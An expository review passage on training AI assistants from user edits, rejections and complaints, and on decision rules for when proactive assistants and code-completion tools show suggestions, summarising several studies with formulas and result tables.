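Stored phrases suit an assistant that has one user and a few dozen edits. A developer with thousands of edits can also use them to fine-tune the model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit supplies three kinds of training data. The user's version is a target text for the model to imitate. The draft and the user's version form a preference pair, with the user's version preferred. The edit distance is a penalty that training can try to reduce.

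In the formulas below, x is the context, y is the model's draft and y′ is the user's version. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model assigns.

**Target text.** Supervised fine-tuning makes the user's version more likely by maximizing the average, over all the edits, of

log π(y′ | x)

**Preference pair.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) maximizes the average of

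log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the formula responds to changes in the model. At the start of training, the model is the same as the original, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of "Thanks, speak soon" and halves that of the formal line, σ gives 0.8.

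**Cost.** The developer first trains a separate model, f, to predict how much the user will edit a given draft. Reinforcement learning then minimizes the average, over drafts that the model in training writes, of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]

The second term discourages the model from moving too far from the original. Since f may be wrong about drafts unlike any in the log, Misra and colleagues' version uses the most pessimistic prediction that is still consistent with the data. (A coding tool could instead base its reward on how much of its code survives in the codebase.)

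The three objectives treat an unedited draft differently. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it as though the user had written it. DPO provides no training signal, because the two halves of the pair are identical and cancel out. The cost method gives the draft a perfect score of zero. If users often leave mediocre drafts alone, supervised fine-tuning and the cost method will train the model to write more of them.

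To prove anything about these methods, Misra and colleagues needed an assumption about how people edit. They call it the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) ÷ π\*(y | x)

The left side compares the chance that the user changes y to y′ with the chance that the user makes the reverse change. The right side compares how often an ideal model would write each text. If the ideal model would write "Thanks, speak soon" to a friend four times as often as the formal line, the user must be four times as likely to replace the formal line with "Thanks, speak soon" as to make the reverse change.

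A user who is equally lazy about every edit doesn't break this assumption, because the laziness lowers both chances and cancels out. But some changes take more effort than their opposites. Deleting a paragraph takes a second, while writing one takes minutes, so a busy user will cut long drafts more often than they extend short ones, even if they like both lengths equally. Under the balance equation, those cuts make the user appear to prefer short emails.

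A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a minimum chance, γ, of turning it into the best possible text. If γ is 0.8, editing removes at least 80% of the gap between the model's range of drafts and the ideal range, but if γ is 0.1, it may remove only 10%. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited texts, so the remaining gap can persist in the trained model, and more data won't close it. DPO uses only the direction of each improvement, and its guarantee doesn't depend on γ, but it does require the balance equation to hold and the log to cover enough different kinds of text. When neither of these methods can do well, the cost method should do best, provided that editing effort is easy to predict and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often.

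Misra and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the two tasks from PRELUDE, but not the cost method, which was hard to implement. They collected 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each of two kinds of user. "Strong" users fixed everything they disliked, while "weak" users fixed only some of it each time. All the tests used strong users.

The table shows the average edit distance over 200 test cases, divided by draft length. This can exceed 1 because the user may add more text than the draft contained. The column headings give the kind of user who supplied the training data. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall from the best method in any of the four settings, again averaged over three runs.

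| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

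As the theory predicted, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning when the training edits came from weak users, although the difference on summaries was small compared with the variation between runs. With strong users, each method did better on one task, and DPO did worse on summaries than no fine-tuning. In early trials, models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition from every method's output before scoring it.

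The late ensemble keeps all three trained models and chooses one for each new task. It tries each model once, and from then on picks the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α √(log t ÷ N)

where t is the number of tasks so far, N is the number of times it has used that model, and α is a constant. The part after the minus sign is larger for models it has seldom used, so it occasionally gives them another chance. The ensemble can therefore adapt to a new user without any further training.

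The late ensemble was not the best method in any of the four settings. Its largest shortfall was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for a single model trained on both objectives, a difference far too small to matter with three runs. A second test with a different simulated user gave a similar result (0.086 and 0.096). With the ensemble, the developer doesn't have to know in advance which method will suit the users. But it spends some turns on worse models, so it will do worse than any single model that is always best.

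### How real people edit

All the training edits in these experiments came from language models, which don't get tired or bored. A person might slightly dislike the assistant's closing but send it anyway because changing it isn't worth three seconds. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models this choice mathematically, with people settling for output that doesn't quite match their preferences because telling the AI what they want takes effort. People whose tastes are close to the average accept the default, so what people write with AI becomes more alike than their preferences are. A developer who treats each accepted text as exactly what its user wanted will overestimate how popular the default is.

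In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both simulated and human editors. The editors revised summaries of Wikipedia articles for a particular audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant learned nothing, another saw the last five pairs of drafts and edits, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

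With the simulated editors, both versions that learned did better than the ordinary assistant after a single summary, then stopped improving. With 30 people who each edited ten summaries, the version that saw past edits showed no significant improvement. The version with the list did improve, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be only deleting sentences. It was also slower to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou concluded that learning from edits had not benefited people in their experiment.

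The simulated editors were easier to learn from because their styles were more extreme and more consistent. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the human editors, who often removed text without rewriting anything. The human editors also rated each draft's suitability before editing it. These ratings correlated only weakly with edit distance (−0.32), so how much people changed a draft was a poor guide to how suitable they thought it was.

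The researchers excluded 16 people from the final sample for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of low effort. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company can't remove such users from its product, and its log would record each untouched draft as a success.

The study is too small to settle whether learning from edits works for people. It used simpler methods than CIPHER and did not look up similar past cases. Its participants were also writing to an imaginary audience for payment or course credit, and were told not to take too long. Misra and colleagues point out that people about to send their own email have more reason to get it right.

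Even a heavily edited text may not be what the user would have written alone. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other in meaning than the texts people submitted, so people had changed the drafts substantially. But the submitted texts were still more similar to each other than texts written without AI. A model that learns to imitate edited text therefore learns partly from its own earlier drafts.

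### When the user's edit is wrong

Some edits make the text worse, and an assistant that always defers to the user will keep them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, AI systems that work through a programming task step by step. People often edit the code while an agent is working on it. Of the real sessions analyzed, 59.0% contained changes by the user.

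The SWE-Touch benchmark gives an agent real software faults to repair and checks the result with automatic tests. A separate AI system wrote small, plausible changes to the relevant code, averaging seven lines, that conflicted with the repairs. The researchers checked that the tests failed with the change alone, passed with a known correct repair, and failed with both together. When an agent reaches that part of the code, the benchmark inserts the change along with a message from a simulated user, up to three times.

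Nine models attempted each of 200 tasks three times. Edits that conflicted with the task lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 fell only from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Interruption alone had little effect. When seven of the models received small edits that fitted the task, their average changed by only 0.1 points, compared with a loss of 7.2 points when the edits conflicted with it.

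Tan and colleagues then examined the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. In another 13.9%, it replaced that code with code that was also wrong. These shares varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures but replaced it incorrectly in 37.9%. Models that more often challenged the user's edit generally lost less performance, but in a separate sample, 28% of the runs in which the agent acted against the edit still failed.

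These agents had evidence that an email assistant often lacks, because the user had described the fault and the agents could run tests. An edit that conflicts with the user's stated goal is more likely to be a mistake than one that changes the style.

The benchmark is a weaker test of the opposite error, undoing an edit the user was right to make. The helpful edits didn't solve the task on their own, so an agent could have deleted one, finished the repair its own way and still passed. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents on both helpful and conflicting edits, so that they don't automatically accept or reverse every change, and ask the user when they can't tell which kind it is. With the message about Mill Lane, the agent would ask about "3am" before the email goes out, since the user might really be planning an early start.

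## Rejection inside a conversation

Users turn down a suggestion in a chat through their next message, or by not sending one, because a chat usually has no Escape key or draft to edit. Suppose a user is planning a house move and the assistant suggests hiring a van. The user might rephrase the original question ("so what's the cheapest way to shift a sofa?"), change the subject to packing boxes, mention that the hire shop shuts at noon, or close the app. If the assistant has already started booking, the user might interrupt it.

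A user who has no objection to the van might also do any of these things. People sometimes change the subject after accepting a suggestion, or close an app because the doorbell rang.

### A planning coach in Slack

In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied how 12 graduate students dealt with PITCH, a planning coach built on GPT-4. For 14 weekdays, PITCH messaged them in Slack every morning to ask about their plans and suggest things like short breaks, and every evening to ask how the day had gone. The researchers labeled what the students did in each of the 336 conversations.

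Plain refusals were rare, averaging 2.5% of a student's turns, although 11 of the 12 students refused something at least once. In 39% of refusals, the student also gave some context. When PITCH asked one student about a healthy snack for a hike, the student explained that they were fasting. Abbas and colleagues connect this to research on human conversation, which has found that people hedge or justify a refusal because a bare "no" can seem harsh.

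Silence was much more common, occurring in 109 conversations (32%). PITCH sent the last message in every conversation, and kept replying even after a student had said goodbye twice, but the researchers counted a student as silent only if PITCH's last message was clearly not meant to end the conversation. Even so, the count doesn't distinguish a student who had gone into class from one who was fed up with PITCH.

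Some apparent changes of subject were late answers. PITCH replied to every message immediately, so it often asked a new question before the student had finished answering the old one. When it asked which task had been most engaging, one student wrote "Yes, I started all of them", which answered the previous question. About 3% of turns were late answers.

When a student gave a reason, a different suggestion sometimes worked. One said a five-minute mindfulness break might not be possible because two meetings were back to back. PITCH proposed a few deep breaths between them. The student agreed, and said that evening that it had helped. Another student had a migraine when PITCH asked about setting aside an hour or two for focused work. PITCH proposed doing it later, then as soon as the student felt better, then after class, until the student wrote "No thanks". The first student's reason ruled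 out only the five-minute break, but the migraine was a reason to stop planning work.

Students refused more often when PITCH rotated through specific goals, such as focused work or exercise, than when its goal stayed the same (3.7% of turns against 1.2%). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the rotating version's insistence on the chosen goal. But students also accepted more suggestions from it (10.5% against 6.6%), so it may just have given them more to respond to.

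### Interrupting and correcting coding agents

A coding agent can take dozens of steps between messages, which gives its users more to object to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. The dataset first came out in April 2026, and by September it contained almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages.

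The researchers divide pushback into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what would be better ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work. The researchers separately count interruptions, in which the user stops the agent partway through its work.

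In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

The timing of an interruption can help explain it. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to leave planning mode, although leaving planning mode made up only 0.1% of its steps overall. Those users had probably seen the plan and didn't want the agent to carry it out. In one session, a user asked the agent to change a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

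Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as a correction, even if the agent did what the user had asked, so the 50.2% figure doesn't mean that users disliked half of what the agent did. They also used a small language model to label the messages. On 100 test messages, its labels matched those of human experts 67% of the time for the exact category and 79% of the time for whether the message was pushback at all.

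The logs also omit some of the most complete rejections. The logging tool saves a session alongside the code the developer commits (adds to the project's permanent record). A developer who throws away everything the agent wrote may never commit anything, and then the session doesn't appear in the data.

### Simulating users who object

Developers can't test a new agent on these recorded users by simply replaying the old messages. A user who complained that the agent committed code too early would have no reason to say so to an agent that waited. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) instead built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. For each session, language models list what the user wanted, their criteria for accepting or rejecting the work, and the conditions under which they raised or dropped a request. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator checks these lists and writes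 a reply in the user's style.

To test whether the simulated users objected to the right things, the researchers ran two versions of an agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had pushed back on and the other to avoid them. Each run's score was

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

where neither count includes the opening request. If an agent met 80% of the goals but needed seven messages from the simulated user, when the real user had sent three, it scored 0.8 × 4 ÷ 8, or 40%.

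The agent that avoided the unwanted actions had a win rate of 66.3% with SWE-WhatIf's simulated users, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be chance. One of the three followed a script of the recorded messages. In 96% of its runs, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with under 6% of SWE-WhatIf's runs.

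But Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted anything they didn't object to, and acknowledge that this ignores people who were dissatisfied but said nothing. There may be many of them. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use a chatbot for tasks of their choice and privately note their reactions to its replies. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations contained 450. Whatever their reaction, people mostly carried on with the task.

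Three leading models were poor at guessing these reactions, even when they could see the user's next message. Their guesses averaged 2.54 on a scale where 1 means no overlap with the user's note and 5 means a full match. Jin and colleagues point out that writing notes may have made people more critical than usual. Even so, an agent that does well with a simulated user could still annoy a real one.

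### Whether complaints can teach a model

Complaints in old chat logs could be a cheap source of training data, but two studies that used them got different results.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs that users shared in return for free access. The researchers looked for messages in which users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the original requests, with or without seeing the user's feedback, and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on those replies.

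The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
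| The same, but GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Giving GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it produced the worst results of the three kinds of training, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also started from WildChat. About 12% of the conversations it used contained dissatisfaction, and 5% contained satisfaction. DRIFT trains a model with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. The worse text is the reply that the user complained about. The model being trained writes the better text after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve, and it writes new ones for each round of training.

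DRIFT raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7 to 51.7, and of a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of general helpfulness, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Part of this gain came from a step before the main training, in which Wang and colleagues trained the model on 491 conversations where the user complained and then liked the revised reply. This step alone raised the win rate to 42.7%. After correcting for the length of replies, it accounts for most of the gain on that test, raising the win rate from 39.7% to 42.1%. The main training then raised it to 42.7%.

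One likely reason the results differ is that Mistral copied a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, while DRIFT had no stronger model to copy. GPT-4o-mini was so much stronger that copying its replies to random requests raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points, leaving little room for complaints to improve it further.

The reason for a complaint also matters. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model that learns to imitate the revised recipe as an answer to the original request may start giving vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it judged that only 47.9% should. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained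 to guess at unspoken wishes may follow WildBench's explicit requests less closely. DRIFT has a similar problem, since the vegan's complaint would make a good recipe the worse text in the pair.

Sometimes the request is the problem. In a second collection, from a website where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to complaints were slightly lower in quality than average. Praise was even less reliable, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with harmful requests. Apart from the 491 conversations, DRIFT doesn't use feedback from satisfied users. It could still learn from users who complained that the chatbot refused a harmful request, though Liu and colleagues found that less than 3% of replies were refusals.

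Some of DRIFT's gains may also come from moving away from the style of older models, regardless of what users thought of it. The replies that users complained about came from older versions of ChatGPT, while a newer model wrote the better ones. Training with older replies that nobody complained about as the worse examples would test this.

Scoring is another difficulty, because language models judged the replies in both studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which a model fixed the user's problem only when it saw the complaint. The judge preferred the fixed reply 34% of the time when a stronger model wrote both versions, and 54% when a weaker one did. These figures are rough, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic labels for whether a reply had fixed the problem.

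Agreement was much better in a test with planted errors. The weaker model fixed 77.9% of errors when the feedback explained how, compared with 42.7% when it received no feedback. On a smaller set, simply saying that the reply was wrong raised the figure from 49.2% to 59.5%. This shows that complaints help a model revise a reply, but the researchers did not test whether training on complaints helps it with later requests.

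*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to learn from a complaint without anyone writing a better answer. In its example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model answers "YES, water is wet", so the user complains. For each word of the reply, the training signal is

log P(word, given the request and the complaint) − log P(word, given the request alone)

If the complaint cuts the model's probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. "YES" should keep most of its probability, so the model can learn which part of the reply was wrong. Developers can also turn follow-ups from dissatisfied users into a reward.

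### Labeling a user's turn

All these methods depend on finding the complaints. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations they had labeled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) makes the task easier by first asking whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then asking for a score. The procedure below also allows for turns that show no verdict.

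1. Find the suggestion that the turn responds to, which may be several messages back.
2. If the turn does more than one thing, label each part separately.
3. If a part has no clear bearing on the suggestion, label it **no evidence**. This covers silence and most changes of subject.
4. If it gives a fact or a change of plan that the assistant couldn't have known about, label it **new information**.
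5. If it points out a mistake, or adds detail to a request that the assistant misunderstood, label it **correction**.
6. If it turns the suggestion down without saying what would be better, label it **rejection**. This includes an interruption without an explanation.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help plan a house move on Sunday.

| The assistant's suggestion | The user's response | Label | What the assistant should do |
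|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a van | "My sister's lending me hers" | New information | Plan around the sister's van |
| Load the van on Saturday | "I said Sunday" | Correction | Change the day and keep the rest of the plan |
| Follow an hour-by-hour timetable | "No timetable. My back's bad today" | Rejection, then new information | Drop the timetable and suggest getting help with lifting |
| Write to the landlord about the deposit | "How do I wrap a mirror?" | No evidence | Explain how to wrap a mirror |
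| Set a reminder to read the gas meter | Closes the app | No evidence | Leave the reminder unset |

If the assistant had suggested calling a crisis line, "no" would still be a rejection, but the assistant would have more reason to suggest it again.

A later message can change a label. If the user reads how to wrap the mirror and then writes "yes, but keep it polite", they are probably accepting the suggestion of a letter to the landlord.

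## Deciding whether to suggest again

Whether to repeat a suggestion depends on how much it could help or bother the user, as well as how likely the user is to want it. After one dismissal, the email assistant in the earlier example estimates a 0.30 probability that the user wants suggested closings. Suggesting another might still be worthwhile if a good closing saves a lot of time and a bad one is easy to dismiss.

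### The display rule

Suppose that, compared with showing nothing, an accepted suggestion is worth B to the user and a rejected one costs C. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the display threshold. If the benefit of an accepted closing is three times the harm of a rejected one (B = 3 and C = 1), the threshold is 25%.

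The reasoning comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which is about software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. In these terms, B is what the user gains if the program acts when they want help, and C is what they lose if it acts when they don't. Horvitz uses p for the probability that the user has a certain goal, such as arranging a meeting. This can be higher than the probability that they accept a suggestion, because someone who wants to arrange a meeting may still turn down help that comes at a bad moment.

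Horvitz applied the idea in LookOut, a program that read each email a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated whether they would want to see their calendar or schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or filled in an appointment for them to check. If it asked and got no answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy even to reply.

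In the email example, p is the chance that the user accepts a closing they have noticed. A closing that nobody notices has no benefit or cost, so the threshold doesn't depend on how visible the panel is. At the start, the user is equally likely to want closings (and accept 60% of those they notice) or not to want them (and accept 5%). This makes the chance of acceptance 32.5%, which is above the threshold, so the assistant shows a closing. One dismissal lowers the chance to about 21%, which is below the threshold, so the assistant stops.

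Ignored closings take longer to have the same effect. The table shows what happens when the user notices only 30% of them. The last column gives the threshold if the penalty for a rejection starts at 1 and grows by 0.25 each time the closing appears.

| Closings ignored so far | Chance of acceptance once noticed | Threshold, fixed cost | Threshold, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 25% | 25% |
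| 1 | 30.0% | 25% | 29.4% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 25% | 36.8% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 25% | 40% |

The assistant stops after the fourth ignored closing if the penalty for suggesting again is fixed, but after the second if the penalty rises, because each ignored closing then raises the threshold for suggesting again as well as reducing the chance of acceptance.

Small changes in the assumptions can change these counts. After three ignored closings, the chance of acceptance is just above 25%, and a starting probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5 would make the assistant stop after two, even if the harm from each suggestion stays the same. The calculation also assumes that the user could notice any of the closings. In the earlier version, where 70% of users had covered the panel with another window, the chance of acceptance is still about 29% after five ignored closings, so the assistant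 would carry on, which neither harms nor helps a user who can't see the panel.

Evidence is mixed on whether frequent suggestions are less welcome. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had been getting suggestions less often, and several developers said they rejected suggestions that came too often. But *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) found no sign that the number of earlier suggestions affected acceptance among nine people typing sentences with a word-completion tool. Looking at an unwanted word took those typists about 50 milliseconds, so they had little reason to tire of the suggestions.

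### Filters in code editors

Code editors need a rule for when to show suggestions because they can make one whenever a programmer pauses. One of the best-known filters became public when a programmer took apart the code of GitHub Copilot, which shows suggested code in gray ahead of the cursor. *copilot internals*, by thakkarparth007, reports that Copilot computed a score from 11 inputs before asking its language model for a suggestion. The inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion. It didn't apply the filter when users opened a separate panel to ask for suggestions.

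The score came from logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights in the June 2022 version. Whether the user accepted the previous suggestion had a weight of 0.997, so an acceptance multiplied the odds by about 2.7. A place in the code that scored 30% after an acceptance would score about 14% after a rejection, and Copilot would make no suggestion.

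GitHub didn't say what the score was meant to predict. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that it was the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. If they are right, a 15% threshold weights the benefit of an accepted suggestion at about 5.7 times the harm of a rejected one. Their own editor, Cursor, builds a threshold into the reward that trains its model.

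De Moor and colleagues tried a similar filter in their own code completion tool. Over two weeks, 34 developers made about 74,000 requests, and the tool switched between filters from one coding session to the next. Without a filter, developers accepted 1.42% of suggestions. With the Copilot-style filter, they accepted 0.62%, although it had blocked 29% of requests. A filter that also used the surrounding code blocked 34% of requests, and developers accepted 1.44% of suggestions.

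This is weak evidence against Copilot's filter. The 0.62% represents only a few dozen acceptances, and the researchers had retrained the filter on data from a different tool. They also had to leave out whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so the test can't show whether taking a rejection into account helps.

JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* reports better results from a filter that runs on the programmer's computer and checks each suggestion after the language model writes it. Its inputs include typing speed, how long ago the programmer last typed, and whether the suggestion repeats nearby lines. In training, JetBrains gave extra weight to suggestions that programmers had explicitly accepted or canceled, and gave less weight to an acceptance if the programmer then edited or deleted the code.

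In A/B tests with users of early releases, the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code written by completion stayed steady. The steady share matters most, because a filter that hid all but the safest suggestions could also raise the acceptance rate, but programmers would then get less of their code from the tool. JetBrains gives no sample sizes.

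### What a filter gives up

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out the threshold in terms of a programmer's time. They studied 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 Copilot suggestions in two weeks and accepted about a fifth of them. In their analysis, a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is at least

(time to read it + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code unaided − time to edit the suggestion)

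If the programmer isn't waiting for a suggestion, the delay wastes none of their time. Suppose the suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and 8 seconds to edit, and the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (20 − 8), or 25%. This is the display rule again, with 3 seconds lost if the programmer rejects the suggestion and 9 saved if they accept it.

In practice, Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well. Their best model for reading time was hardly better than always guessing the median, so they predicted only whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. Their filter works in two stages. If the existing code makes the answer clear enough, the filter decides without generating a suggestion. Otherwise, the language model generates one, and the filter uses it to decide whether to show it.

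On past data, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. A stricter version could have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. Because programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, the stricter filter would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted, compared with about 6% for the milder one.

With B = 3 and C = 1, even the stricter filter would be worth using, because the hidden suggestions had an average acceptance rate of 8.7%, far below 25%. The filter would raise the acceptance rate of the remaining suggestions to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but expect this to be too high. Their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. They didn't test the filter with programmers, but report that a minimal version went into a later release of Copilot. GitHub announced "enhanced contextual filtering"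 for Copilot in *Smarter, more efficient coding*.

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion may depend as much on what they are doing as on the suggestion itself. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had labeled what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, such as thinking about their code or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't contain them, so a filter will sometimes treat a rejection caused by bad timing as evidence of a bad suggestion.

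Mozannar and colleagues also found that choosing suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them can favor very short ones. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and cut each one off at every possible point, from the first word or symbol to the full solution. Then they had a model pick the version it predicted a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the model had at least one line of the solution as context, it chose a version from the first fifth of the full length for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it chose a single word or symbol.

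Short suggestions win because they contain less that could be wrong. The programmer may well accept the word "return", but it saves almost no typing. (The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have added to the bias if Copilot tended to offer short ones.)

The display rule avoids this problem if B reflects how useful each suggestion is. Suppose a rejection counts as a loss of 1. A short closing with a 60% chance of acceptance and a benefit of 1 has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A full closing paragraph with a 40% chance and a benefit of 6 has an expected value of 2.4 − 0.6, or 1.8. The assistant should offer the paragraph, even though the user is more likely to reject it.

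### Estimating need as well as acceptance

A proactive agent has another reason to keep quiet, which is that the user may accept help they didn't need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a paper from February 2026, therefore estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that they would accept it. In the rule they derive, the agent speaks when

chance of acceptance ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of missed help)

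If missed help is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25% when the user certainly needs help. It rises to 40% when there is a 50% chance that the user needs help, and to 77% when there is a 10% chance.

A threshold like this works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that users accept about 30 of every 100 suggestions to which the agent gives a 30% chance of acceptance. PRISM corrects its estimates using a separate set of labeled examples. It makes a quick estimate first and reasons at length only if the result is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, which happens in about 11% of cases.

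Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a collection of recorded activity from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the user needed each offer and would accept it. About 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier system and 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that had supplied its training examples. PRISM still offered help on almost 99% of the occasions that called for it. Human judges also preferred PRISM to DeepSeek-R1, though they judged 26% of PRISM's offers unwanted.

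However, these results don't test the rule above. An appendix gives a different formula for the threshold and notes that all the reported results use it:

chance of need × cost of missed help ÷ (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of missed help)

This reverses the effect of need on the threshold. With the same costs, the threshold rises from 23% when there is a one in ten chance that the user needs help to 75% when the user certainly does. PRISM's low rate of unwanted offers may therefore come more from its training than from its threshold. When the model was tested before that training, a fixed threshold of 50% did better than one that varied with need (28% of offers were unwanted, against 32%). Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, but the reversed formula could also explain it.

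### The value of waiting

The display rule compares showing a suggestion now with never showing it, but a system can usually wait and decide later, when it knows more. *Proactive Service Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, includes this option in a general framework with four actions: staying silent, asking a question, offering something the user can reject (such as a draft), and acting directly. The value of staying silent includes whatever the agent might gain by watching longer, and the agent chooses another action only if that action is worth more.

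A different user might want suggested closings only on formal emails, which make up half of their messages. They accept 60% of closings on formal emails and 5% on the rest. If the assistant suggests a closing before it knows whether the email is formal, the chance of acceptance is 32.5%. That is above the 25% threshold, and the suggestion has an expected value of 0.3.

If the assistant waits until the user has typed a greeting, it can tell the two kinds of email apart and make a suggestion only on formal ones. Each suggestion is worth 1.4 (0.6 × 3 − 0.4), and half the emails get one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7. Waiting is the better choice unless the user has more than a 57% chance of finishing the closing first.

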